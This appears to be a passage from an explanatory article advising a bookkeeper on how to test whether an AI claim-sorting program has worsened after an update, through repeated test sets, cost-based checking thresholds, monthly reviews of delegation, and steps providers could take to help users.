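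Twenty claims are too few to reveal a small change. If accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, she would see five or more errors only about 4% of the time, and she would need roughly 220 claims to detect the drop reliably. She can learn more from a small set by comparing the new answers with the old ones claim by claim. Three new errors on domestic claims would be worth investigating even if the program now got three more foreign claims right.

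Using the same claims each time also helps her tell whether the program has changed or her work has become harder. If the program makes more errors on her daily work but not on the test claims, her work has probably become harder. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so their users should run each test more than once. If the program learns from corrections, she should not give it the correct answers to the test claims, because it may then get those claims right without improving at anything else.

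She needs about 20 test claims of each kind to judge the tasks separately. If the program does well on domestic claims and badly on foreign ones, she can delegate the domestic claims to it without deciding how much to trust it overall.

How much to check depends on the risk and cost of an error. Suppose a check takes £1 worth of time and catches any error. If 5% of the program's answers are wrong, checking is worthwhile when an error would cost more than £20. Just after an update, she might assume a 20% chance of error until she has run her tests, and check every claim where an error would cost more than £5. She should also check a few claims at random where an error would cost little, or she won't notice if the program gets worse at them.

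These steps can correct what she believes about the program, but they may not change a settled routine. She could set a date each month to decide again who should sort each kind of claim. This idea follows from the threshold in Gao and Lee's model, and a monthly review should also help with ordinary habit.

Providers could make all of this easier by announcing which kinds of task an update has changed, avoiding new errors where users have learned to rely on the system, and rechecking its stated confidence before release. They could also show people who have stopped using a feature what it would have done with their recent work. The bookkeeper could then find out that the sorting works again without trusting it first.
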